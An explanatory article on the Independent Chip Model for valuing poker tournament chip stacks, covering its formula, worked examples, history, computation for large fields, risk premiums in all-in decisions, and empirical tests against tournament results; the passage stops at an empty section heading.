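# The Independent Chip Model: why nonlinear payoffs justify risk aversion

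## Turning a chip stack into prize money

The Independent Chip Model (ICM), also known as the Malmuth–Harville method, is a formula that estimates how much prize money a stack of poker tournament chips is worth. It calculates each remaining player's expected winnings from the players' chip counts and the list of prizes. Poker players use it to divide the prizes when they agree to stop early, and to judge whether a risky hand is worth playing. Its best-known consequence is that a player who wants only to maximize expected winnings should turn down many bets that would break even or gain chips on average.

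### Cash games and tournaments

Poker players bet chips on who holds the best hand of cards. In a cash game, a player can take chips off the table and redeem them at face value, as an article in the magazine Card Player explains, so a hundred dollars in chips is worth a hundred dollars to every player, rich or poor. A player who loses all their chips can usually buy more.

Tournament chips have no cash value. Gilbert (2009), in *The Independent Chip Model and Risk Aversion*, describes the usual format, the freezeout, in which everyone starts with the same number of chips, a player who runs out is eliminated, and play continues until one person holds every chip. The last player standing takes first prize, the last player eliminated takes second, and so on until the prize money runs out. Unless the tournament is winner-take-all, the winner finishes with all the chips but only part of the money,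 which Gilbert likens to making the winner hand some of the chips back.

A tournament stack can only have an expected value, which is the sum of each prize the player might win multiplied by the chance of winning it. This expected prize money is the player's equity. Hilger, in *Tournament Equity*, describes it as the average a player would win if the tournament were played out from that point a million times. Chip EV is the expected change in a player's number of chips from a decision. In a cash game, the choice with the best chip EV also has the best expected money, but in a tournament it may not.

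A risk-neutral person ranks options by expected value alone, however widely the results vary. A player who is risk-neutral about money may still avoid risking chips, because losing chips may cost more money than winning the same number would bring in. Will Ma, who taught a poker course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, distinguished this from ordinary caution. He imagined a tournament that pays the top 50, with 55 players left. Someone who plays for fun might pass up a profitable gamble just to be sure of winning something for once. Ma thought this a reasonable personal choice, but it is unrelated to the ICM, which concerns players who want the highest average winnings.

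### The formula, step by step

Suppose *n* players remain, with stacks s₁, s₂, … sₙ and a total of S chips. The chance that player *i* finishes first is that player's share of the chips:

P(*i* is first) = sᵢ / S

Now suppose that player *j* has won. Take *j*'s chips out of play. The chance that *i* finishes second is *i*'s share of what is left:

P(*i* is second, given that *j* is first) = sᵢ / (S − sⱼ)

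If a given opponent wins, a player's chance of finishing second is the player's share of the chips left after removing the winner's. The overall chance of second place is the sum of these chances across all possible winners, each weighted by that winner's chance of winning. The calculation for third place removes the chips of the first two finishers, and the same method continues down to the last place that pays. A player's equity is the sum of the prizes, each multiplied by the player's chance of finishing in that place.

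Hilger's article, which draws on Collin Moshman and Douglas Zare's book *The Math of Hold'em*, compares the model to bingo, a comparison that also explains the word "independent". Every chip carries a number. Someone calls a number at random, and the owner of that chip wins the tournament. A second call, from the other players' chips, decides second place.

Gilbert justifies the rule for first place by considering a player with a share *x* of the chips whose expected gain in chips is zero on every hand, as it would be among equally skilled players. Let *f* be the chance that this player wins the tournament. The player gains the other 1 − *x* of the chips by winning and loses *x* otherwise. Since the expected gain is zero, *f*(1 − *x*) − (1 − *f*)*x* = 0, so *f* = *x*. No comparable argument covers the lower places, whose probabilities depend on how chips pass between players. Diaconis and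 Ethier (2020), in *Gambler's Ruin and the ICM*, call that part of the method heuristic.

A case with three players is small enough to work in full. Anna has 50 chips, Ben has 30 and Carl has 20. The prizes are $50, $30 and $20. There are six possible finishing orders:

| First, second, third | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Anna, Ben, Carl | 50/100 × 30/50 | 30.0% |
| Anna, Carl, Ben | 50/100 × 20/50 | 20.0% |
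| Ben, Anna, Carl | 30/100 × 50/70 | 21.4% |
| Ben, Carl, Anna | 30/100 × 20/70 | 8.6% |
| Carl, Anna, Ben | 20/100 × 50/80 | 12.5% |
| Carl, Ben, Anna | 20/100 × 30/80 | 7.5% |

Anna comes second in the third and fifth rows, so her chance of second place is 33.9%. Her equity is 50% of $50, plus 33.9% of $30, plus 16.1% of $20, or $38.39. The same sums for the other two give:

| Player | Chips | First | Second | Third | Equity |
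|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50 | 50.0% | 33.9% | 16.1% | $38.39 |
| Ben | 30 | 30.0% | 37.5% | 32.5% | $32.75 |
| Carl | 20 | 20.0% | 28.6% | 51.4% | $28.86 |

Half the chips are worth well under half the prize money. Anna's chips are worth about 77 cents each and Carl's about $1.44. Ma worked through the same case in his class, with every prize a tenth the size, and pointed out that the result is plausible even without a formula. Carl is guaranteed at least the $20 third prize and has some chance of doing better, so his equity must be more than $20. Anna might not win the $50 first prize, so her equity must be less than $50.

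Li and Huang (2026), in *ICM Out! Better Tournament Strategy from Computed Continuations, vs. Solvers and LLMs*, give the general reason: the leader can win no more than first prize, while a short stack can still win one of the lower prizes. The value curve is concave, meaning that it flattens as the stack grows, so losing chips lowers a stack's value by more than winning the same number raises it. For the same prizes and 100 chips, if one player holds a share *x* of the chips and two opponents split the rest equally, the formula for that player's stack reduces to 60 + 10*x* − 40/(1 + *x*) dollars.

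| Chips held | Equity | Added by the last 20 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20.00 | |
| 20 | $28.67 | $8.67 |
| 40 | $35.43 | $6.76 |
| 60 | $41.00 | $5.57 |
| 80 | $45.78 | $4.78 |
| 100 | $50.00 | $4.22 |

A player with 40 chips who bets 20 of them on a coin flip stands to lose $6.76 or gain $5.57, so on average the bet breaks even in chips but loses money.

The curve bends less early in a tournament. In Hilger's article, ten players each pay $10 for 1,000 chips, and the top three win prizes. A player who doubles up on the first hand goes from $10 of equity to $18.44, not $20. The curve is straight in a winner-take-all tournament, where equity is the chip share multiplied by the prize. It is also straight once two players remain, because both are already sure of second prize and are playing only for the difference between second and first.

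### Why chip share is the wrong way to divide the prizes

Players at a final table sometimes agree to stop and share out the remaining prizes. Diaconis and Ethier have seen three players do this in proportion to their chips, which sounds fair and can produce absurd results. They show this with the last three players of the 2019 World Series of Poker Main Event. The three did play on, for prizes of $10 million, $6 million and $4 million, but suppose they had settled:

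| Player | Chips | Split by chip share | Split by ICM | Prize actually won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossein Ensan | 326.8 million | $12.696 million | $8.388 million | $10 million |
| Alex Livingston | 120.4 million | $4.678 million | $6.287 million | $4 million |
| Dario Sammartino | 67.6 million | $2.626 million | $5.325 million | $6 million |

Under the chip-share split, Ensan would have collected nearly $2.7 million more than first prize, although he had not yet won the tournament. Sammartino would have received about $1.4 million less than third prize, which he was already guaranteed. Neither of the other two players had any reason to accept such a deal.

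One fix is to give each player the $4 million that all three were sure of and divide only the other $8 million by chips. Ensan then gets $9.08 million, which is below the $10 million first prize but still about $690,000 above his ICM equity. The $8 million consists of $6 million extra for the winner and $2 million extra for the runner-up. Dividing the $6 million by chips is correct, since Ensan's 63% of the chips gives him a 63% chance of winning. But 63% of the runner-up's $2 million is far too much for him, because he usually wins and so has only about a 29% chance of finishing second.

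### From horse races to poker

The formula is older than its use in poker. Diaconis and Ethier trace it to R. Duncan Luce, who introduced it in the psychology of perception in 1959. In Luce's model, each option has a weight, and a person picks each with probability proportional to its weight. Repeating the choice among the remaining options produces a complete ranking.

The next contribution came from horse racing, where Harville's *Assigning Probabilities to the Outcomes of Multi-Entry Competitions* (1973, reprinted 2008) derived the probability of every possible order of finish from each horse's chance of winning and one added assumption. Harville applied the method to 335 thoroughbred races, taking each horse's chance of winning from how the public had bet. Robin Plackett published the same model in 1975, also for horse races, and statisticians now call it the Plackett–Luce model.

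Mason Malmuth brought the idea to poker in a 1986 article in *Poker Player Newspaper*, which he reprinted in his 1987 book *Gambling Theory and Other Topics*. He replaced the horses' chances of winning with the players' shares of the chips. The article was about rebuys, the second purchases of chips that some tournaments allow, rather than final-table deals or all-in bets. Malmuth argued that rebuying was mathematically correct when the prizes were percentages of the pool, contrary to the conventional wisdom of the time. His conclusion fits the curve above, where the first chips in a stack are worth the most. The name "Independent Chip Model" came later. Diaconis and Ethier remark that "Luce–Harville–Plackett–Malmuth" might be the proper name if the choice were based on chronology. According to Gilbert, the National Basketball Association had since 1990 used essentially the same procedure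 to award the first three picks in its draft of new players.

### Computing it for thousands of players

Three players can finish in six orders, ten in about 3.6 million, and thirty in roughly 2.7 × 10³². A computer can easily go through every order for ten players, but no computer can do so for thirty. A better method tracks which players have already finished and ignores their order, but the number of possible groups still doubles with each extra player. Inariba (2026), in *Near-Exact Computation of Independent Chip Model Placement Probabilities for Thousands of Players*, puts the practical limit of both methods at about 30 players.

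The usual way around this is Monte Carlo simulation, which generates many random finishing orders with the right odds and counts how often each player lands in each place. *Empirical Validation of the Independent Chip Model* (Kim, 2025) used it for every group of eleven or more players, with at most 10,000 simulated orders per group. Simulation is adequate for rough answers but slow for precise ones. Inariba estimates that, in a field of 4,000 players, estimating a one-in-a-thousand chance to within a tenth of a percent of its value would take about a billion simulated orders and two days of processor time. A solver, a program that searches for near-optimal poker strategies, may need thousands of ICM calculations, and small errors in equity can change the strategy it produces.

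Inariba, who works at the poker software company GTO Wizard, starts from a different description of the same odds, in which each player has an alarm clock that rings at a random time. A clock that hasn't rung yet has a chance of ringing in the next instant proportional to its owner's stack, however long it has been silent. The waiting time follows an exponential distribution with a rate equal to the stack. The owner of the first clock to ring wins the tournament, the owner of the second is runner-up, and so on.

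The first clock to ring is player *i*'s with probability sᵢ / S, no matter when it rings. The time already spent waiting doesn't affect the clocks that haven't rung, so each remaining player's chance of being next is proportional to their stack, exactly as in the ICM.

If one player's clock rings at time *t*, an opponent with stack *s* has already finished with probability 1 − e^(−*st*), independently of the other opponents. The player's place then depends only on how many opponents have finished, and a program can compute the probability of each count by adding opponents one at a time. Averaging over all possible values of *t* gives the chance of each place without listing the finishing orders.

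Carl's 20 chips make an easy check. He finishes third if both other clocks ring before his, and the chance of that is the integral, over all times *t* from zero onward, of

20e^(−20*t*) × (1 − e^(−50*t*)) × (1 − e^(−30*t*))

which comes to 1 − 20/70 − 20/50 + 20/100, or 51.4%, the same figure as in the table.

Mathematicians came across this integral decades ago while studying lists in which each item moves to the front when someone looks it up. In October 2026, Inariba published a fast and very accurate way to evaluate it. His method uses one fixed set of times for all players. At each time, the program combines the factors for all players once, then divides out each player's own factor to find the odds for that player's opponents. Calculating every player's chance of finishing in every place takes 0.2 seconds on a single processor core for 1,000 players, and 7.6 seconds for 4,000 players.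 On test cases with known exact answers, the largest relative error in any player's equity was about four parts in a hundred trillion.

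## Deciding whether a gamble is worth taking

A player facing a bet needs three numbers: the equity after declining, the equity after accepting and winning, and the equity after accepting and losing. The ICM formula gives each of them from the stacks that all the players would then hold. If *p* is the chance of winning, accepting is worth *p* × win + (1 − *p*) × lose on average. Setting this equal to the value of declining gives the break-even probability:

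break-even = (decline − lose) / (win − lose)

The gamble is worth taking if the chance of winning is higher than the break-even probability in prize equity. Using chip counts in the same formula gives the break-even probability in chips, and the risk premium is the difference between the two probabilities.

Suppose Anna, Ben, Carl and Dana have 25 chips each and are playing for prizes of $50, $30 and $20, with nothing for fourth place. Ben goes all-in, betting all his chips, and only Anna can still call. For simplicity, the example omits the small forced bets that start each hand.

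- If Anna folds, the four stacks stay equal and her equity is $25.
- If she calls and loses, she finishes fourth and gets nothing.
- If she calls and wins, she has 50 chips against 25 each for Carl and Dana. She then comes first half the time, second a third of the time and third a sixth of the time, which is worth $38.33.

Anna needs a 65.2% chance of winning (25/38.33) to break even in prize money, but only 50% (25/50) to break even in chips. The difference, 15.2 percentage points, is the risk premium. If the hand is a fair coin flip, calling is worth $19.17 on average, which is $5.83 less than folding. Ben also loses $5.83 on average. Carl and Dana gain what Anna and Ben lose. Whoever wins, Carl's and Dana's equity rises from $25 to $30.83 each, because one rival has gone and both are now sure of a prize.

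Economists have a similar measure, the probability premium. *Probability Premium and Attitude Towards Probability* (2021) defines it as the increase in the chance of winning that would make someone indifferent to a bet with equal stakes and even odds. Anna's 15.2 points fit that definition, except that her reluctance comes from the prize list, not her tastes.

### Using the formula at the table

In his class, Ma worked through a real hand he had played. With four players left, he had reraised as a bluff with a jack and a ten, and an opponent had gone all-in. Calling would have left him with about 402,000 chips if he won and about 107,000 if he lost. The pot offered him odds of two to one, so he needed to win 33% of the time to break even in chips. When he put the stacks and prizes into an ICM calculator, the chance he needed rose to 39.6%, a premium of more than six points even though a loss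 would not have eliminated him. Against the hands he thought his opponent would play this way, he had roughly a 36% chance of winning. Calling would have gained chips on average but lost money, so he was right to fold.

Ma estimated that a quick player would need a minute or more to do this during a hand. Solvers now do it routinely. Inariba notes that they use ICM equities as the payoffs at the end of a hand, either directly or as a starting point for better estimates.

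Players also use a shortcut called the bubble factor, named after the "bubble", the stage just before the prizes begin. Vasiliev's *The Bubble Factor and the Bubble Factor Table* defines it as the equity a player would lose if the bet failed, divided by the equity the player would gain if it succeeded. Anna's is 25/13.33, or 1.875. For an even-money bet, the break-even probability is the bubble factor divided by the bubble factor plus one, so Anna's is 1.875/2.875, again 65.2%. In Vasiliev's example, a player's stack is worth 29.23% of the prize pool and would be worth 40.16% if doubled. The bubble factor is 2.67, so the player needs to win about 73% of the time to break even.

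Both versions assume the bet has only two outcomes, but poker hands can also end in a tie. *How much equity do you need to call all-in?*, a post by Q. on the blog of the ICM calculator ICMIZER, gives a case close to Anna's. Folding is worth 23.53% of the prize pool and winning is worth 38.33%, so the simple formula requires a 61.4% chance of winning. Suppose both players have a pair of aces. The caller wins only about 2% of the time, but about 96% of the time the players split the pot and the caller keeps a stack worth 25%. Calling is therefore worth 24.75%, which is more than folding, so it is correct. When ties matter, the player has to include them as a separate term in the average.

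### Where the premium comes from

It is tempting to put Anna's caution down to the danger of elimination. Changing the prizes while keeping the stacks, the bet and the $100 total shows that this can't be the whole explanation:

| Prizes | Decline | Win | Lose | Break-even | Cost of a fair flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 to first only | $25.00 | $50.00 | $0 | 50% | $0 |
| $50, $30, $20 | $25.00 | $38.33 | $0 | 65.2% | $5.83 |
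| $33.33 to each of the first three | $25.00 | $33.33 | $0 | 75% | $8.33 |

In every row, the loser is eliminated with nothing. Only the value of winning changes, and it falls as the prizes become more equal. The winner-take-all tournament has no premium, even though a player eliminated there also gets nothing.

The premium also exists when neither player can be eliminated in the hand. Suppose Anna and Ben bet only 10 chips each, with the original prizes. Anna's equity rises to $30.88 if she wins and falls to $17.69 if she loses, so she needs a 55.4% chance of winning to break even.

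The premium disappears once two players remain, because the value curve is then straight. If first prize is *F* and second prize is *G*, a share *x* of the chips is worth *G* + (*F* − *G*)*x*. Both *G* and *F* − *G* cancel out of the break-even formula, so the break-even probability is the same as the one calculated from chips.

Equal prizes are common in satellites, tournaments whose prizes are seats in a larger tournament. Ma considered one with eleven players left, equal stacks and ten seats to win. A player who calls an all-in bet and wins is sure of a seat, but a player who folds already has a 10/11 chance of one. Calling therefore requires about a 91% chance of winning the hand. Even a pair of aces, the best starting hand, wins less often than that.

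Bryan Devonshire describes an even more extreme case in Card Player. In a 2010 satellite with thirteen seats and fourteen players left, a player at another table had just gone broke. At Devonshire's table, a player facing an all-in bet could win a seat just by folding. He called anyway and lost. Folding was worth exactly as much as calling and winning, so his break-even probability was 100%.

The break-even probability also depends on the stacks of players outside the bet. In *Diminishing Marginal Value*, Zolotow (2008) imagines four players competing for 50%, 30% and 20% of the prize pool. Three have 4,499 chips each and the fourth has 3. He calls elimination "a complete disaster" for any of the three big stacks. Those players can each expect to win a prize by waiting for the fourth to go out, so one of them needs about a 77% chance of winning to break even on an all-in bet against another,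 compared with 65.2% when all four stacks are equal.

*Computing an Approximate Jam/Fold Equilibrium for 3-player No-Limit Texas Hold'em Tournaments* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2008) gives a similar example with stacks of 5,000, 4,900 and 100. The player with 4,900 can fold and expect about $40, or take a coin flip against the leader that is worth about $50 if they win and $20 if they lose. The flip is worth about $35 on average, and the player would need to win two times in three to do as well as folding.

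### Gilbert's two theorems

Gilbert proved that, for bets between two players, the results in these examples don't depend on the numbers chosen. He defined a fair bet as one that can change a player's stack but leaves its expected size the same, counting any further betting in the hand.

His theorems have two conditions. No prize may be smaller than the prize for the place below it, and at least one remaining player must end up with less than second prize. The second condition rules out winner-take-all tournaments, where second prize is zero and nobody can get less. It also rules out play between the last two. When both conditions hold, the ICM implies that:

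1. A fair bet lowers a player's expected prize money if only one other player can gain or lose chips in the hand.
2. A fair bet between two players raises the expected prize money of everyone else.

The proof starts by splitting the tournament into simpler contests, each of which pays equal prizes. Anna's prizes of $50, $30 and $20 are the same as $20 for first place alone, plus $10 for each of the first two, plus $20 for each of the first three. The winner collects from all three contests and gets $50. The effect of a fair all-in flip on Anna is then:

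| Contest | Value if Anna folds | Value if she flips | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 for first place | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0 |
| $10 for each of the first two | $5.00 | $4.17 | $0.83 |
| $20 for each of the first three | $15.00 | $10.00 | $5.00 |

A fair bet doesn't lower her expected value in the first contest, because it doesn't change her average share of the chips. Gilbert had to show that her value in the other contests is concave in the size of the bet.

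Take the contest that pays two places. Let Anna's share of the chips be *x* and Ben's be *y*, and suppose that Ben wins an amount *w* from her, which is negative if he loses. Anna's chance of finishing first is a straight line in *w*. So is her chance of finishing second to Carl or Dana, since the bet doesn't touch their chips. The curve comes from her chance of finishing second to Ben, which is

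(*y* + *w*) × (*x* − *w*) / (1 − *y* − *w*)

Gilbert rewrites this as the chance that Ben wins, minus the chance that Ben wins and somebody other than Anna comes second:

(*y* + *w*) − (1 − *x* − *y*) × (*y* + *w*) / (1 − *y* − *w*)

The first term is linear. In the second, the bystanders' share, 1 − *x* − *y*, doesn't change with the bet. It is multiplied by Ben's share divided by everybody else's combined share, a ratio that rises faster and faster as Ben's stack grows. The second term therefore curves upward, and subtracting it from a straight line makes Anna's value concave, so a fair bet lowers its average. Contests that pay more places add further factors of the same kind, and Anna's value stays concave.

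The second theorem uses the same ratio, since Carl's chance of finishing second to Ben is Carl's share of the chips multiplied by it. Because the ratio curves upward, Carl gains more when Ben wins chips from Anna than he loses when Ben loses the same number to her. This supports the familiar advice, which Kim repeats, to stay out of trouble while other players clash.

### Bets among three players

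Neither theorem extends to every bet among three or more players. The first fails, for example, when three players remain, two places pay and all three players join a fair bet. The total prize money is fixed, so they can't all lose equity, and at least one of them must gain unless the bet leaves everyone's equity unchanged.

Gilbert's explicit counterexample is stranger because a bystander loses. Four players compete for three prizes of one unit each. A makes a fair bet with B and C in which a coin flip decides whether A wins 8 chips from each of them or loses 8 to each.

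| Player | Chips before | Equity before | Equity with the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140 | 0.9952 | 0.9914 |
| B | 10 | 0.5256 | 0.5316 |
| C | 10 | 0.5256 | 0.5316 |
| D (not in the bet) | 50 | 0.9536 | 0.9455 |

The two short stacks gain because they win and lose together. Each starts with a 52.6% chance of a prize. If they lose the flip, each has only 2 chips, but so does its main rival for the last prize, so its chance falls only to 50.1%. If they win, each has 18 chips and a 56.2% chance, mostly at D's expense. Each therefore risks about 2.4 percentage points to gain 3.6.

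Gilbert says such cases are rare with many players. He also proved that everyone outside the bet gains when several players each stake a fixed amount and one of them wins all the stakes with a probability proportional to their own. This common kind of bet is equivalent to a series of fair bets between two players. The result doesn't apply to the counterexample because B and C can both win at once.

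### Caution about chips and caution about money

Anna folds even if she is risk-neutral about money, because $25 is more than $19.17. A personal dislike of variance would give her a further reason for caution. If she values each prize at its square root, so that $100 is only twice as good as $25, her break-even probability rises from 65.2% to 69.7%. Of the 19.7 percentage points above an even chance, the prize structure accounts for 15.2 and her attitude to money for 4.5.

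In a winner-take-all tournament, even a personal dislike of risking money does not change whether Anna should take the flip. She wins either the whole prize or nothing, and every player prefers a higher chance of the prize. She should therefore accept any bet that increases her expected chips.

Zolotow treats a player's attitude to money and the effect of the prize list as separate influences on tournament play. Players with little money, especially those who got in through a satellite, may give up some expected winnings to be sure of a prize. Rich players may barely notice a small prize and take extra risks to reach a large one. Attitudes to money can therefore make players more or less cautious, while the effect of the prize list is the same for everyone. Ma advised professionals who find the swings too large to enter smaller tournaments rather than turn down profitable bets.

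### Why calling is harder than betting first

The risk premium does not mean that players should always bet less. A player who bets all-in can win without the better hand if everyone else folds, and the premium gives opponents a reason to fold. A player who calls the bet can win only by having the better hand.

In the example with four equal stacks, suppose Ben has already put in a forced bet of 2 of his 25 chips. Carl and Dana fold, and Anna considers going all-in. If she does, Ben can fold and keep 23 chips, or call and end the hand with either 50 or none. To break even by calling, he needs a 46% chance of winning in terms of chips, but 61.8% in terms of money. He should therefore fold many hands that he would call with in a cash game.

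The premium also applies to Anna if he calls. Suppose she would win 35% of those hands. Her bet breaks even in chips if Ben folds 79% of the time, but to break even in money she needs him to fold 90% of the time. The bet improves only if Ben's extra folding makes up for her extra risk. The formula alone can't determine whether it does, because each player's best choice depends on what the other will do.

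Ganzfried and Sandholm calculated what happens when both sides adjust. They looked for an approximate equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain much by changing alone. Their game had three players with equal stacks and prizes of $50, $30 and $20, and each player could only fold or go all-in. They compared it with a single cash-game hand with the same stacks and forced bets:

| Decision | Tournament | Cash game |
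|---|---|---|
| First player goes all-in | 37.6% | 35.5% |
| Second player goes all-in after a fold | 65.2% | 63.3% |
| Second player calls the first | 8.8% | 23.4% |
| Third player calls the first, after the second folds | 14.5% | 30.8% |
| Third player calls the second, after the first folds | 27.3% | 46.6% |
| Third player calls after two all-in bets | 2.1% | 19.7% |

Players call much less often in every situation, but they bet first slightly more often. In this game, the extra folds make up for the bettor's own risk premium.

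Ma compared the situation to two drivers approaching an intersection. Both want to go first and neither wants a crash, so a driver who visibly can't stop forces the other to wait. An all-in bet is a similar commitment because the bettor can't take the chips back. In the satellite with eleven equal stacks, the first player to go all-in with almost any cards should win the forced bets, since nobody can profitably call.

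The threat of elimination is weaker from a player with a short stack, because anyone with more chips can call and survive a loss. It is stronger from the chip leader, who, as Li and Huang point out, can go all-in and be certain of surviving, while an opponent with fewer chips must risk them all or fold. The threat also fails against opponents who call when they shouldn't. Ma recalled going all-in with hands as weak as a jack and a two and losing to someone who called with an ace and a jack. He considered such calls terrible, but they cost both players money.

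## How accurate the model is

Inariba's method calculates the ICM almost exactly, so any remaining error comes from the model's assumptions. The first-place rule holds if each player's expected change in chips is zero on every hand. The rule for the lower places is less secure because, as Gilbert notes, the ICM did not come from a model of how chips move between players.

If Anna wins, for example, the formula calculates Ben's and Carl's chances of second place from their current stacks. But Anna can win only by taking all their chips, and by the time one of them goes out, the other's stack may be very different.

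### Comparison with gambler's ruin

Diaconis and Ethier checked the Independent Chip Model's odds for the lower places against gambler's ruin, a model in which two players picked at random flip a fair coin for one chip each round until one player has all the chips. With three players left, a flip can lead to six equally likely positions, so the chance of any finishing order is the average of its chances from those six. Solving these equations for every possible division of the chips gives the exact odds in gambler's ruin.

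They applied both models to the last three players of the 2019 World Series of Poker Main Event, the same three for whom a split by chip share gave absurd results:

| Player | Third place, ICM | Third place, gambler's ruin | Equity, ICM | Equity, gambler's ruin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensan | 7.5% | 5.1% | $8.388 million | $8.437 million |
| Livingston | 32.4% | 32.1% | $6.287 million | $6.293 million |
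| Sammartino | 60.0% | 62.7% | $5.325 million | $5.270 million |

Both models give each player the same chance of winning first prize. They differ only on the chances of finishing second and third, and those prizes are $2 million apart. Ensan's lower chance of finishing third therefore adds only about $49,000 to his equity.

The two models can differ much more on the probability of an individual finishing order. Suppose two players have one chip each and the third has 298. Under the ICM, the leader goes out first about once in 45,000 tournaments. Under gambler's ruin, this happens about once in 3 million. Both short stacks would have to survive while the leader lost everything, but one of them goes broke after three flips on average. Across all divisions of 300 chips among three players, the gambler's ruin probability of a given order ranges from 0.015 to 1.15 times the ICM probability.

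Diaconis and Ethier also looked at the final four of another 2019 event, where Kazuki Ikeuchi held 83% of the chips. His chance of going out first was tiny under both models, but about 26 times as high under the ICM (0.12%) as under gambler's ruin (0.0045%). Multiplying their probabilities by the prizes gives him an equity of about $1.255 million under the ICM and only about $3,000 more under gambler's ruin.

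The effect on Anna's all-in decision is small too. If she wins, she has 50 chips and Carl and Dana have 25 each. Her chance of finishing third is then 16.7% under the ICM and 14.2% under Diaconis and Ethier's calculation for gambler's ruin. Using their figure raises the value of winning from $38.33 to $38.58 and lowers her break-even probability from 65.2% to 64.8%.

Diaconis and Ethier call the ICM inadequate as an approximation to gambler's ruin, though "roughly useful" for single-digit accuracy. They were judging its probabilities for complete finishing orders. In these examples, its equities approximate gambler's ruin much more closely than that.

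### What happens if every hand is all-in

Gambler's ruin moves one chip at a time, whereas poker players can bet their whole stack. In *The Dependent Chip Model (DCM)*, Besalú (2021) has every remaining player go all-in on every hand, with each equally likely to win. The winner can take no more from each opponent than the winner's own stack, so a player with a large stack can survive a loss to a smaller one. Players neither gain nor lose chips on average, so their chance of finishing first is again proportional to their stack.

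The chances of finishing in the lower places change much more than they do under gambler's ruin. With stacks of 1,000, 500 and 100, the leader's chance of finishing third falls from 4.9% under the ICM to 0.9%. If the prizes are $100 and $50, the shortest stack is worth $8.54 instead of $12.88.

Besalú gives a hand in which the two models lead to opposite decisions. Four players are competing for prizes of $50, $30 and $20. Two of them started the hand with 1,000 chips each. One has put in a forced bet of 200, and the other goes all-in. The players with 2,000 and 3,000 chips have folded. The player facing the all-in expects to win 40% of the time if they call.

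| | Chips | Equity, ICM | Equity, DCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | 800 | $15.23 | $9.57 |
| Call and win | 2,000 | $31.86 | $30.71 |
| Call and lose | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Break-even probability | 40% | 47.8% | 31.2% |

The call is exactly fair in chips. Under the ICM it loses about $2.50, as Gilbert's first theorem requires. Under the DCM it gains about $2.70, so the risk premium is negative. Gilbert's theorem is about the ICM and need not hold in every reasonable tournament model.

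The reversal happens because folding would leave the player with the shortest stack. In Besalú's model everyone is all-in again on the next hand, which the player would have only a 25% chance of surviving. Besalú admits that constant all-ins are unrealistic, but argues that each one can stand for a series of ordinary hands. He considers the DCM more realistic than the ICM, although he compared it only with the ICM, not with tournament results. The example does identify a real weakness in the ICM, because a short-stacked player who must soon gamble anyway has less reason to wait than the ICM implies.

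### Results from real tournaments

The largest test against actual results is Kim's, which covers 2,500 end-of-day chip counts and 33,478 players. Kim scaled the remaining prizes in each tournament to add up to one, then compared each player's winnings with the ICM's prediction. The ICM's mean squared error was 0.00430, compared with 0.00677 for a baseline that assumed players would finish in order of their chips.

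The baseline is easy to beat because it treats a player one chip ahead the same as a player far ahead. Even a perfect model would have some error, because it would predict a player's average prize rather than the single prize the player actually wins.

Kim's second test looked for bias. It used the 1,504 chip counts with ten or fewer players, 9,962 players in all:

| Stack size | Average winnings minus ICM prediction, as a share of the remaining prizes |
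|---|---|
| Largest quarter | +0.56 percentage points |
| Middle half | −0.06 points |
| Smallest quarter | −0.44 points |

The middle figure is too small to distinguish from zero. The other two are statistically significant, but Kim treats the players as independent, even though a larger prize for one player leaves less for the others at the same table. The true uncertainty is therefore greater than reported.

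The errors are small, given that the average player in this sample won about 15% of the remaining prizes. They are also far smaller than the corrections in Besalú's examples, where the DCM gives the leader 1 to 5 percentage points more of the prize pool than the ICM does. This comparison doesn't match stacks or prizes, but it suggests that the DCM overcorrects.

Two earlier studies also found that large stacks did better than predicted. *In the Money* (Scott, Sher and Paz, 2024) examined 25 World Series of Poker Circuit tournaments. Players in the top quarter by chips on the final day won moderately more than the ICM predicted, mostly at the expense of medium stacks, while short stacks came closest to their predictions. Kim puts the study's final-day sample at 294 players and reports that each extra dollar of predicted winnings went with about $1.14 of actual winnings.

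Tony Henke's 2007 master's thesis, *Is poker different from flipping coins?*, tested only the chance of finishing first at World Poker Tour final tables. The thesis is no longer available, but Gilbert reports that small stacks won somewhat less often than their chip shares implied and large stacks somewhat more often. Kim's results from a larger sample match Henke's for short stacks but differ from those of Scott and colleagues.

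Henke's result concerns the part of the formula that was supposed to be reliable. If the result was not due to chance, some players at those tables were gaining chips on average and others were losing them. Gilbert suggests either that the model is flawed or that differences in skill had produced the unequal stacks.

### Better stacks or better players?

The two explanations have different consequences for the risk premium. If a large stack is worth more than the ICM predicts no matter who holds it, and a short stack less, the value curve bends less than the formula implies. Winning a big pot then adds more money than the ICM predicts, and a player who follows the model will be too cautious. But if better players tend to hold the larger stacks, they would have beaten the predictions with any stack, and their results are little evidence of what an extra chip is worth.

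Skill differences in poker are large. Levitt and Miles (2011) found that players identified beforehand as highly skilled earned an average return of over 30% at the 2010 World Series of Poker, compared with −15% for everyone else. Kim's data compare different players with different stacks, so they can't separate the effect of skill from the effect of stack size. A better test would compare equally skilled players after some had gained chips by luck, for instance by winning all-in bets with even odds.

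How cautious a player should be also depends on skill. Gilbert describes a model by Bill Chen and Jerrod Ankenman in which a player has a constant chance of doubling up before going broke. Suppose this chance is 60% for a strong player who holds a quarter of the chips in a winner-take-all tournament. The player must double up twice to win, so the chance of winning is 36%. Doubling the stack immediately would raise that to 60%, so an all-in bet to do so is worthwhile only if the player wins it more than 60% of the time (0.36/0.60). Under the ICM, the break-even probability is only 50%. In Chen and Ankenman's model, it is 40% for a weak player with a 40% chance of doubling up.

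A strong player should therefore be more cautious than the ICM implies, and a weak player less cautious. Gilbert warns that this model is unsuitable late in a tournament, when the opponents' individual stacks matter, but even then a strong player has more future opportunities to lose by going broke, which is the reason for the difference.

*Evaluation of equity models for tournament poker* (Melcher, 2015) avoided the problem of skill by calculating an approximate equilibrium for a large simplified tournament. The ICM still undervalued large stacks, so skill can't fully explain the bias. The Roberts model, a newer formula, was about as accurate overall and also undervalued large stacks, but by less.

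Melcher also found that the chance of winning was not proportional to chips in this game. One likely reason is that players protecting their prize money fold hands that would break even in chips. When players with few chips fold more, a leader who bets aggressively can collect their forced bets. Playing as cautiously as the ICM implies may therefore make the model's assumption about first place less accurate. This caution also makes a large stack more valuable, which is a reason to take some gambles that are unprofitable under the ICM.

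### Forced bets, position and future play

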